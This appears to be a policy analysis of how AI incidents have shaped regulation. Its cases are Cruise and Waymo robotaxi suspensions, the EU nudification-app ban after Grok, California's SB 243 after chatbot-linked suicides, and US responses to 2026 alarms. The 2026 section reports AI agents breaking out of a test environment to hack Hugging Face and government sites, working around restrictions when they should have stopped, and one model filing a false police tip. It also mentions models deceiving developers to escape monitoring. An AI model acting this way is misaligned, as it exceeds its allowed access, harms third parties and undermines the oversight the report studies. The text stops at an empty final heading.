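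Some campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that a disaster becomes a warning only if people already know what it would mean. They imagine an AI system that controls intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients. At first the deaths would appear as separate local stories, and hospitals would blame a power cut or a faulty software update. By the time investigators found the common cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or stopped following the story. The campaigners therefore want to teach the public in general terms why advanced AI is dangerous, because nobody can predict which failure will come first.

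This need not conflict with the framework's requirement that a warning be unexpected, because someone can understand what an event would mean and still be shocked when it happens. For example, a person who believes that no AI system could break out of a secure test environment, but that a breakout would be very serious, is well prepared to learn from one. Someone with no opinion about breakouts may just find the news strange.

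The evidence from other fields mostly favours preparation. The 1986 nuclear notification treaty grew out of guidelines that already existed, and critics of gain-of-function research had argued their case for more than a decade before the 2025 order. But much of this evidence concerns organised groups with a specific proposal. There is less evidence that educating the general public beforehand changes what a legislature does.

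Preparation may also fail to persuade informed sceptics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues asked people who disagreed about AI risk what would change their minds. Sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 0.1%, and said that a series of escalating AI disasters that killed 100,000 people or caused more than $10 billion of damage would raise it only to about 0.25%. Some may have expected society to react strongly enough to remove most of the danger, which would make the small change reasonable. Even so, the result suggests that a disaster will not end the argument among experts.

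*Preparing for a warning shot* acknowledges that planning for one carries a risk. People who have been waiting for a dramatic failure may exaggerate an ambiguous one. If their account is then discredited, officials will trust them less when a clearer failure comes.

### National security officials as the audience

Many discussions of warning shots assume an audience that already understands AI risk and would be deeply alarmed if an AI system were caught copying itself to an outside computer. Some people who follow American AI policy argue that national security officials matter more, and that they would see the same event as an odd fault that the company had found and fixed. These officials would worry more about an AI system that could design new weapons of mass destruction, find software flaws that impressed intelligence agencies, or suddenly give an army a large advantage.

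There is a good case for concentrating on security officials, who can act quickly under existing powers and do not need television to learn about a problem. In 1992, a written cable from an ambassador prompted President Bush to ask for more information about the famine in Somalia. One suggestion is to prepare a few dozen people instead of millions, by persuading intelligence analysts to list in advance the events that would indicate serious danger from AI. When one of those events happened, the president's daily intelligence briefing could report that an agreed warning sign had appeared.

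But these officials may respond by building the dangerous technology faster. One reply to Soares pointed out that Western governments took physicists' warnings about nuclear weapons seriously and built the bomb. A general would see an AI system that found thousands of software flaws as a weapon that China might get first.

The failures most likely to alarm security officials tend to involve people misusing AI or a rival country gaining from it. These failures strengthen the case for export controls, tighter security at AI companies and more military spending. They give much weaker support to rules meant to stop AI systems from acting against their makers' wishes, which is the danger Soares was writing about.

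## Robotaxis, sexual deepfakes and chatbot deaths: AI incidents that led to binding rules

Some AI failures have already led to binding rules. Since 2023 California has taken one company's driverless cars off its roads and another's off its freeways. The European Union (EU) has banned apps that undress people in photographs, and California and New York have regulated companion chatbots. The fastest response took six days and the slowest took more than a year. The speed depended mostly on whether a government agency already had the power to act.

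### Cruise: 22 days to a suspension

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in central San Francisco and drove off. The impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

The press covered the crash immediately, and many early reports wrongly blamed the robotaxi for the first collision. The fire department's statement did not mention the other driver. Cruise counted 165 pieces of press coverage and more than 2,500 social media mentions, its biggest spike for any incident. These figures come from an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. Executives described themselves as "under siege" and spent the night planning how to show that a human had caused the crash. They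 showed reporters a video that ended before the dragging.

By the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. That day Cruise briefed California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. Cruise's staff tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and never mentioned the dragging aloud. The DMV later said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a safety driver. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says the main grounds were that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

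Bad publicity alone does not explain the suspension. Coverage peaked three weeks earlier, and much of it blamed Cruise for something its car had not done. If the coverage had caused the suspension, the DMV would probably have acted during that peak, but its officials met with the company three more times first. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". The firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and interviewed no regulators, but its finding is fairly believable because it embarrassed its own clients. The coverage did contribute indirectly, because Cruise's leaders were so intent on correcting the false story that they left out what regulators most needed to know.

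Cruise also had organised opponents. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi-like services, had let Cruise and its rival Waymo expand in San Francisco. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine. According to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* (2023), the city attorney had already asked the commission to reconsider. The Teamsters union had backed a bill to require human operators in heavy vehicles. The bill had easily passed both houses, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The DMV did not need a new law to suspend Cruise, and the commission suspended the company's passenger permit soon afterwards.

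### How a permit lets an agency act quickly

Most products stay on sale until a regulator, court or legislature finds a reason to remove them, but a driverless car may not use California's public roads unless its maker has a permit. The DMV can suspend that permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public, even if no one has been hurt. The suspension lasts until the company convinces the DMV that it has fixed the problem, and the company loses business in the meantime. American nuclear regulators had the same advantage after Three Mile Island.

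Until 2026, the California DMV's only formal options were to suspend or revoke a permit. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, explains that when Cruise cars were causing trouble in August 2023, officials thought a suspension too drastic and instead negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet.

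By June 2026 the DMV had taken formal action against only two companies. The other was Pony.ai, whose test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. Federal investigators found that tiny rounding errors had shut down the car's driving system. The DMV quickly withdrew the company's driverless permit over the crash, although it was not a national scandal. An agency that has the power to act evidently doesn't need heavy coverage to use it.

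The Cruise case also influenced later rules, but much more slowly. The DMV published draft regulations in August 2024, almost eleven months after the accident, and finished them on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that the department could now limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive. According to the legislative briefing, these powers mirror the voluntary deal with Cruise. The industry also gained something, because the same regulations opened California's roads to heavy driverless trucks.

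In 2024 the legislature passed a narrower law, AB 1777, which lets emergency officials order driverless cars to stay out of an area and lets police report their traffic violations. The law responded to complaints from San Francisco officials that began before the accident. In January 2023 the county's transportation authority asked the state to reject citywide commercial service by Waymo because driverless cars kept obstructing traffic.

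### Waymo: six days and no injuries

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. A clip of this circulated widely. On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and that its cars didn't hit anything there (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

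The clip may have mattered a little, since a DMV spokesman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that the encounter with the patrol had contributed to the order. But the department's main reason was that Waymo cars kept entering construction zones. The DMV had already responded with restrictions and corrective measures when they did so on 18 May. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company paused freeway rides that month and then told federal regulators about more than a dozen incursions. So the DMV knew about the problem long before the clip. The order also became public only on 17 November, and officials acting mainly to satisfy viewers would probably have announced it at once.

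The powers adopted in April made this decision easier. Without them, the DMV could only have suspended the whole service, negotiated or done nothing. A full suspension would have been hard to justify on safety grounds, since Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A freeway restriction disrupted less of the service, and the DMV can lift it once Waymo shows that its cars reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority.

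### Sexual deepfakes: from a school to Grok

In October 2023 a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that students had been sharing AI-generated nude images of their classmates. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) traces the aftermath through press reports. Police struggled to investigate because they never recovered any of the images. Parents organised meetings and demanded more from the school. One 14-year-old, who said more than 30 girls were affected, started a charity and went to Washington with her mother to press for a law. State legislators promised to make such images a crime, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill.

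New Jersey passed its deepfake law in April 2025, about eighteen months after the school found out about the images. In May 2025 the federal Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and required platforms to remove them on request. These laws mainly punish the people who make or share the images and mostly don't regulate the companies that make the software.

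Richards and her co-authors found, to their surprise, that some of the strongest demands for action followed incidents in which nobody knew who had built or used the AI system. Most of these incidents involved deepfakes, and the researchers suggest that people campaigned partly because victims had no legal recourse. This qualifies the idea that a warning needs clear attribution, since the public could see that AI had made this kind of abuse easy without knowing which app had produced the Westfield images.

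The next scandal had an obvious company to blame. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, would edit photographs of real people to remove their clothes. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) attributes this to an update of Grok's image-editing tools and reports that many of the images showed women or minors. X restricted the feature in mid-January, and on 26 January the European Commission opened a formal investigation under the EU's existing rules for online platforms.

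It probably helped that anyone could reproduce the failure. *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'* (Shaffer Shane, 2023) describes a similar earlier case. In September 2020 a Twitter user posted long images with Barack Obama's face at one end and Senator Mitch McConnell's at the other. Twitter's cropping algorithm centred McConnell each time. Other users repeated the test with their own pictures, including some of characters from *The Simpsons*, and Twitter eventually stopped using an algorithm to crop faces. Shaffer Shane argues that the test spread because it was easy to copy and its results made sense out of context. Grok's images had both qualities. However, Twitter could easily end its controversy by changing its own product, and that case produced no new law.

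### A ban attached to a delay

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already listed prohibited uses, so lawmakers only had to add nudification apps to the list. They could do so through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment the Commission had proposed on 19 November 2025, before the Grok scandal, to make the Act simpler for companies to follow.

Members of the European Parliament added the ban. The Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, which sets out their March 2026 position, describes it as new. Negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 7 May, which the European Commission welcomed in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July, about seven months after the scandal began, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

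The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the ban covers systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It also covers systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images. The second part matters more for a product like Grok, which has many legitimate uses. It also extends the ban beyond one company, since every developer of a general image tool now has to take precautions.

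The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, which are its most demanding general requirements apart from the bans. They cover AI used in areas such as recruitment, education, policing and border control. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026 and will now start on 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as machinery, will start on 2 August 2028. Some other rules began on time, including duties to label deepfakes and to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

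The ban passed so quickly partly because it was in the same package as the postponement. The amendment appeared in the EU's official journal only nine days before the high-risk duties would have begun (ComplexDiscovery, *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools*, 2026). Governments and companies that wanted the delay needed the whole package to pass by then, and hardly anyone would publicly defend nudification apps. A separate ban would have had no such deadline and might have taken much longer.

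The Grok scandal probably explains why the AI Act amendment bans nudifier apps. The Commission's proposal contained no such ban, and Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links it to worldwide outrage over Grok. But some ban might have come anyway, because the idea was already circulating. The British government had announced in December 2025 that it would outlaw nudification tools.

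The Commission proposed the delay first, and it would probably have passed without the ban, so it would be unfair to call the ban a distraction. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the negotiations for Parliament, defended both parts in European Parliament's *AI Act*, saying that companies needed legal certainty and that the apps humiliated real people, overwhelmingly women. Months of outrage over an AI product produced a narrow prohibition, but the EU still relaxed its general AI rules, delaying the wider duties by up to sixteen months.

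### Chatbot deaths and SB 243

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. Few people outside his community heard about his death until October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and national newspapers reported the case, so the lawsuit was the focusing event for policy.

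Other deaths support this interpretation. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who had used the same service, died in November 2023, but her case became widely known only when her parents sued in September 2025. Earlier in 2023, a Belgian newspaper reported the suicide of a man who had spent weeks confiding in a chatbot. Politicians expressed concern, but the case did not lead to a law on companion chatbots. No American parent was suing a company over it, and most legislators were still unfamiliar with the technology.

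California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 on 30 January 2025, 100 days after Garcia sued, and she campaigned for it with him. That May, New York included rules on companion chatbots in budget legislation. In August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in ChatGPT before his suicide, sued OpenAI. Raine's father and Garcia both testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September. Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, 48 days after the Raine family's lawsuit and almost a year after Garcia's.

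SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it has to remind the user every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It also has to take steps against sexually explicit content. People harmed by a violation can sue.

Padilla's original bill would also have restricted features designed to keep users coming back and required outside audits, but legislators removed both provisions before the final vote. On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept children away from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He argued that the bill could amount to banning minors from using companion chatbots. So even with intense public attention and grieving parents present, California adopted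 the less burdensome rules and rejected the most burdensome one. A supporter of Newsom's decision could reasonably object that AB 1064 was too broad, but burdensome general restrictions are usually open to that criticism.

Companies made some changes that SB 243 did not require. OpenAI introduced parental controls in late September 2025. A month later, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, a large concession for a service popular with teenagers.

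Legal liability probably played a big part. In May 2025 a federal judge had let most of Garcia's claims proceed, so Character.AI faced a real prospect of paying damages. Courts, like permit agencies, can act without a new law. But the Federal Trade Commission had also begun an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and the publicity was terrible. We therefore can't separate the effects of litigation, regulation and reputation.

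### Which rules were already on the way?

| Incident | Binding result | Time between them | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars enter a construction closure, 5 November 2026 | Bar from California freeways | 6 days | Permits, new powers to restrict them, a record of similar incidents |
| Cruise car drags a pedestrian, 2 October 2023 | Suspension of driverless permits | 22 days | Permits, local opponents |
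| Grok undresses people in photographs, around New Year 2026 | EU ban on nudification apps | About 7 months to enter into force, 11 to apply | A list of prohibited uses, an amendment with a deadline |
| Garcia sues Character.AI, October 2024 | SB 243 | Almost 12 months | Liability law, but no SB 243 text |
| Students share fake nudes in Westfield, October 2023 | New Jersey criminal law | About 18 months | A federal bill, organised parents |

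Agencies using existing powers got results in days or weeks, while new laws took at least seven months. Five cases are too few to prove a general rule, but the difference is unlikely to be a coincidence because legislatures move more slowly than agencies.

SB 243 is the best evidence that an AI incident can lead to a law. Padilla wrote it after Garcia's lawsuit and campaigned with her, and its provisions on suicide closely match what she said had gone wrong. The Raine case came seven months after the bill, so it could not have prompted it. The case may have helped the bill pass, although many bills to protect children online pass in California without a similar tragedy.

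The nudification ban is nearly as convincing, but it moved quickly in large part because it was added to an existing amendment. In the robotaxi cases, by contrast, the DMV already had the power to act before the Cruise accident and the construction closure, and both times it seems to have responded more to what it learned than to what the public saw.

In California and the EU, some of the new restrictions came with changes that industry wanted. The California DMV's new powers came with permission for driverless trucks, and the EU's nudification ban came with a delay to its high-risk AI rules. The pairing may be a coincidence, but it is a sensible way to build a majority. A list of new restrictions can therefore mislead readers about the overall direction of policy.

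### Incidents that produced nothing

The table includes only incidents that led to a rule. To estimate how often incidents lead to rules, we would also need to count those that didn't.

Robotaxi crashes provide the best count, because federal rules require companies to report them whether or not a journalist notices. According to the California legislative briefing, companies had reported 1,352 crashes in California since 2021. Nationwide, they had reported 218 crashes with injuries and two deaths over the same period. The DMV had taken formal action against two companies over a slightly longer period. This is a low rate, but the DMV was probably right not to act on most of the crashes. Most were minor, and more than half of those reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions, in which the driver behind is often at fault.

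Some larger failures also led to no action against a permit. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off the traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo updated its software. Until then, the DMV had learned about stranded cars only from news reports and social media. The April 2026 rules require companies to report such stoppages themselves.

Regulators acted more slowly on Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot. Because a human driver remains responsible, Tesla did not need a driverless permit to sell it, so California had no such permit to suspend. Federal regulators obtained a recall of about two million cars in December 2023, more than seven years after Autopilot's first known fatal crash in 2016. Waymo, by contrast, lost access to freeways within six days of an incident that injured nobody. Part of the reason for the difference is that people blamed Tesla's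 drivers. Richards and colleagues found that journalists were more willing to blame the company when its cars hit parked police cars and fire engines.

The AI Incident Database is the closest thing to a complete list of AI incidents. In March 2025 it contained 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports. Its editors have tagged public responses to incidents since 2023, but only 48 incidents, about 5%, had a tagged response.

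The 5% figure doesn't measure how often AI incidents lead to action. The tag was meant for statements by the companies responsible, but only five of the 163 tagged reports contained a direct official statement. The rest mostly contained comments to journalists or the reactions of victims, campaigners and legislators. Editors also didn't look systematically for new laws.

A more serious problem is that volunteers and editors add incidents to the database from published reports, almost all in English. News organisations prefer surprising or controversial events, and a few prolific contributors supply a large share of the entries. One contributor told Richards and her co-authors that they stopped looking for articles about an incident when they ran out of time or further articles added nothing new. The number of reports on an incident is therefore a poor measure of how much attention it received.

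Two flaws in the database work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which has the larger effect. It omits failures that nobody reported, which almost certainly changed no laws, so AI failures look more likely to change laws than they are. It also defines harm loosely and so includes many minor incidents that no government should be expected to act on, which makes failures look less likely to change laws.

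The database also can't show whether coverage matters, because every incident in it received some. Eisensee and Strömberg could compare disasters that made the news with similar ones that didn't. A comparable study of AI would need a list of failures compiled without relying on the press.

The database is more useful for comparing similar incidents. Richards and her co-authors examined seven cases in which a large technology company harmed its own users and some response followed. In three of them, authorities held the company to account, including under existing trading and data laws. The other responses were mostly insubstantial, such as a statement or a temporarily disabled feature. After Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages in 2016, for example, no regulation applied and the company published a blog post. Seven cases are very few, but they fit the pattern in California,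 where the response depended heavily on the powers authorities already had.

Police use of AI led to even less change. The database contains seven incidents involving ShotSpotter, which tries to locate gunfire from sound recordings. In one, a man in Chicago spent nearly a year in jail before prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence. Among incidents where a government body harmed the public using a known company's system, the main recorded change was in Detroit, where police adopted more safeguards for facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. A wrongful arrest is at least as vivid as a car in a construction zone, but no outside agency had issued a permit it could withdraw.

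Mandatory reporting could eventually provide a better count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes the EU AI Act's deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which range from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for most other harms. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, generally allows fifteen days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But the EU definition covers only harm that has already happened. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this raises the risk of catastrophe, but it counts a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. Many of the near misses that would be most useful as warnings could therefore go unreported unless a company chose to disclose them.

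## The AI alarms of 2026 and what the US government did

The hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 was a near miss that became public partly because the victim reported it. In mid-July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and the agent turned out to be OpenAI's. The next five months are the closest thing yet to a direct test of whether a frightening AI failure changes American policy. But several alarms came in quick succession and a congressional election fell in early November, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one alarm.

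### The July hack and the kill switch bill

OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agent combined one of the company's GPT models with an unreleased one, and that the test prompted them to attempt advanced attacks. OpenAI called the resulting break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" and said it was adding stronger protections around its training and tests.

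The damage to Hugging Face was small, nobody was hurt, and there was very little to film. People could also reasonably disagree about how alarming the incident was. It was a warning shot because the models broke out of their test environment and attacked a company that had nothing to do with the exercise. But OpenAI had prompted them to hack, which makes the incident sound like a poorly contained test.

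Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the House "kill switch" bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. A company that failed to build the required shutdown switch could face fines of up to $2 million a day. The fines could reach $20 million a day if a company refused an order from the Department of Homeland Security to shut down or limit a model in an emergency, such as a loss of control. The department's cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

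The switch is a modest demand, since most companies would want to be able to turn off their own product. Letting the government order a shutdown goes much further, because it would have standing authority over private companies' models. Even so, Moran did not present the bill as a way to slow the industry, saying that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should."

The kill switch bill appeared so soon after the hack that its sponsors had probably done some of the work beforehand, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict. Moran had introduced his incident-reporting bill in June, and Lieu co-chaired a House Democratic commission on AI. The hack probably determined when the bill came out and gave its sponsors a very good example to use, but it is less likely to have given them the idea.

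### The September warnings

The next alarm was a public warning, not an accident. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current employees backed him. One was Evan Hubinger, who in 2022 had hoped that warning shots would change how AI companies behaved. Another, Samuel Marks, wrote that human extinction could come within a few years.

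Three days later, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week.

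More proposals followed:

- John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to introduce a kill switch bill in the Senate on 16 September.
- Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems. They had introduced it in September 2025, so neither the hack nor the warnings can explain why it existed.
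- Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, were promoting a broader bill called the Frontier Act.
- On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, as Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported. Representative Greg Casar was working on it with him.

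By then, members of the House and Senate had introduced dozens of AI bills. But Bullis (2026) noted in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that some were meant to help the industry grow, so the total is a poor measure of enthusiasm for regulation.

The House had four working days left before a six-week recess lasting until after the election. Some Democrats asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI safety before it left, and instead scheduled a vote on a narrower bill about data centres. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a fairly weak one on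 consumers' electricity costs.

The Senate did no better. Senators told Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, that none of the main bills was moving. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the chance to act before the election as "essentially shut". By 29 September, the bipartisan talks had stalled and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), although the bill had been nearly ready nineteen days earlier.

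### The case against new rules

Trump was the main obstacle. Over the weekend of 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the AI race to slow down to avoid a catastrophe. On Monday, Trump answered him and other industry figures in a series of posts (Edelson, 2026, *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*). He called the campaign against AI a "sick conspiracy" and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". In another post, he called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax.

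Along with the insults, Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory powers" over AI companies. The June export controls on models from Anthropic, a leading AI company, were some evidence for this. They applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it had to cut off everyone.

Existing law fits the July hack less well. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that consumer protection law and state injury law could be used against AI companies. But he warned that criminal laws, including those on hacking, can require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the July attack on Hugging Face, which would make prosecution difficult.

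Trump's other main argument was about China. "Whoever wins AI — wins!" he wrote, and Johnson said that Congress should not "smother American innovation". A strict rule that bound only American companies could make them lose their lead. This is a serious objection to Sanders's ban, but a much weaker one to a shutdown switch or a duty to report incidents, because neither would delay a new model by much.

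Trump also found it suspicious that the companies wanted regulation. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, links to the post in which Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had called for rules that could bankrupt them. One obvious explanation is that the companies expected to influence the rules. A large company can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a small competitor, and it may prefer a weak national law to strict state ones.

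On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which people with this suspicion could cite as evidence. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, the people evaluating AI models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

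Self-interest explains that draft better than it explains the warnings. Coxon gave up shares in a company that was preparing to go public at a possible value of more than $2 trillion. Anthropic warned investors in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a statement unlikely to attract most of them. The company could easily have been sincere about the danger and still have wanted the law that would cost it the least.

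The doubters also included a senior House Democrat, who told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility.

### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia met Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for four layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it.

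Outside evaluation and board oversight would be real safeguards if the companies carried them out properly. The text also mentions possible future laws or regulations. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Basu interpreted the government as having made self-regulation its official response to the year's failures. Robles (2026) similarly reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president had praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

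Like the relief flights to Ethiopia in 1984, the accord let a government under pressure show that it was doing something while giving up almost nothing. It may have displaced more than those flights did, since senators were trying to write a binding alternative that month. But their talks had already stalled by the morning of the ceremony, so the accord did not stop that bill and at most made it easier for Republicans not to pursue it.

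On the first day of self-regulation, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report is a good reason to doubt that a promise from the same executives would be enough.

Trump also signed an executive order that day. It replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official use, according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order did not regulate anything.

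### The Senate hearing and the liability bill

Hawley chairs the subcommittee that held the 30 September hearing, which helps explain how it happened despite his party's position. He invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks.

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) shows how isolated Hawley was. He compared AI agents to any other product and argued that a company that recklessly made one should pay if the agent crashed a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank. Most of the other Republicans talked about competition with China. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears but said the country had to keep innovating. Ashley Moody of Florida, a partial exception, asked the witnesses about transparency and incident reporting. The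 Democrats wanted mandatory standards. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the panel, thought more people were realizing that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

One of the witnesses, Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of the testing group Apollo Research, wanted evaluations to be required while companies were still developing a model and using it internally. The July hack happened at that stage, so a rule that applied only to released products would not have covered it. He also wanted companies to keep the reasoning that models write out as they work, so that investigators could reconstruct what an agent had done and why. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had argued with Soares in 2022 about whether governments would respond to a warning, also testified.

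By the next day Hawley had introduced a liability bill with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. The bill would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Hawley had said beforehand that developers would be responsible for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Ohm urged Congress to go further by adopting strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm even if no one was careless.

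A liability law is relatively easy to set up because it needs no new agency. Its main weakness, as the July hack shows, is that a company might pay very little for a failure that implied something far worse. Limited data and some credentials are not worth much in damages. Criminal penalties would deter companies more, but prosecutors would still have to prove recklessness.

### The false police tip and the FTC

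In September Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website. On 9 October Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases a model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

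In one case in July, a small Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted very little police time. The incident is still easier to picture than stolen credentials, because anyone can imagine detectives following a false lead or questioning an innocent person. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay before Anthropic detected and reported the tip "unacceptable". A law requiring prompt incident reports would address part of that complaint, but a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

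The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, went further than Congress. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The investigation had begun in the summer, so the September warnings probably did not prompt it.

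This was the federal government's most forceful action against AI companies over these alarms. Companies have to answer a subpoena, and Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. But the FTC can act only against unfair or deceptive practices. It has a good case if a company exaggerated its safeguards to customers, but a weaker one if the company described them accurately and they failed. Companies may also disclose fewer near misses if they expect each disclosure to lead to a subpoena.

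### Guardrails agreed with China

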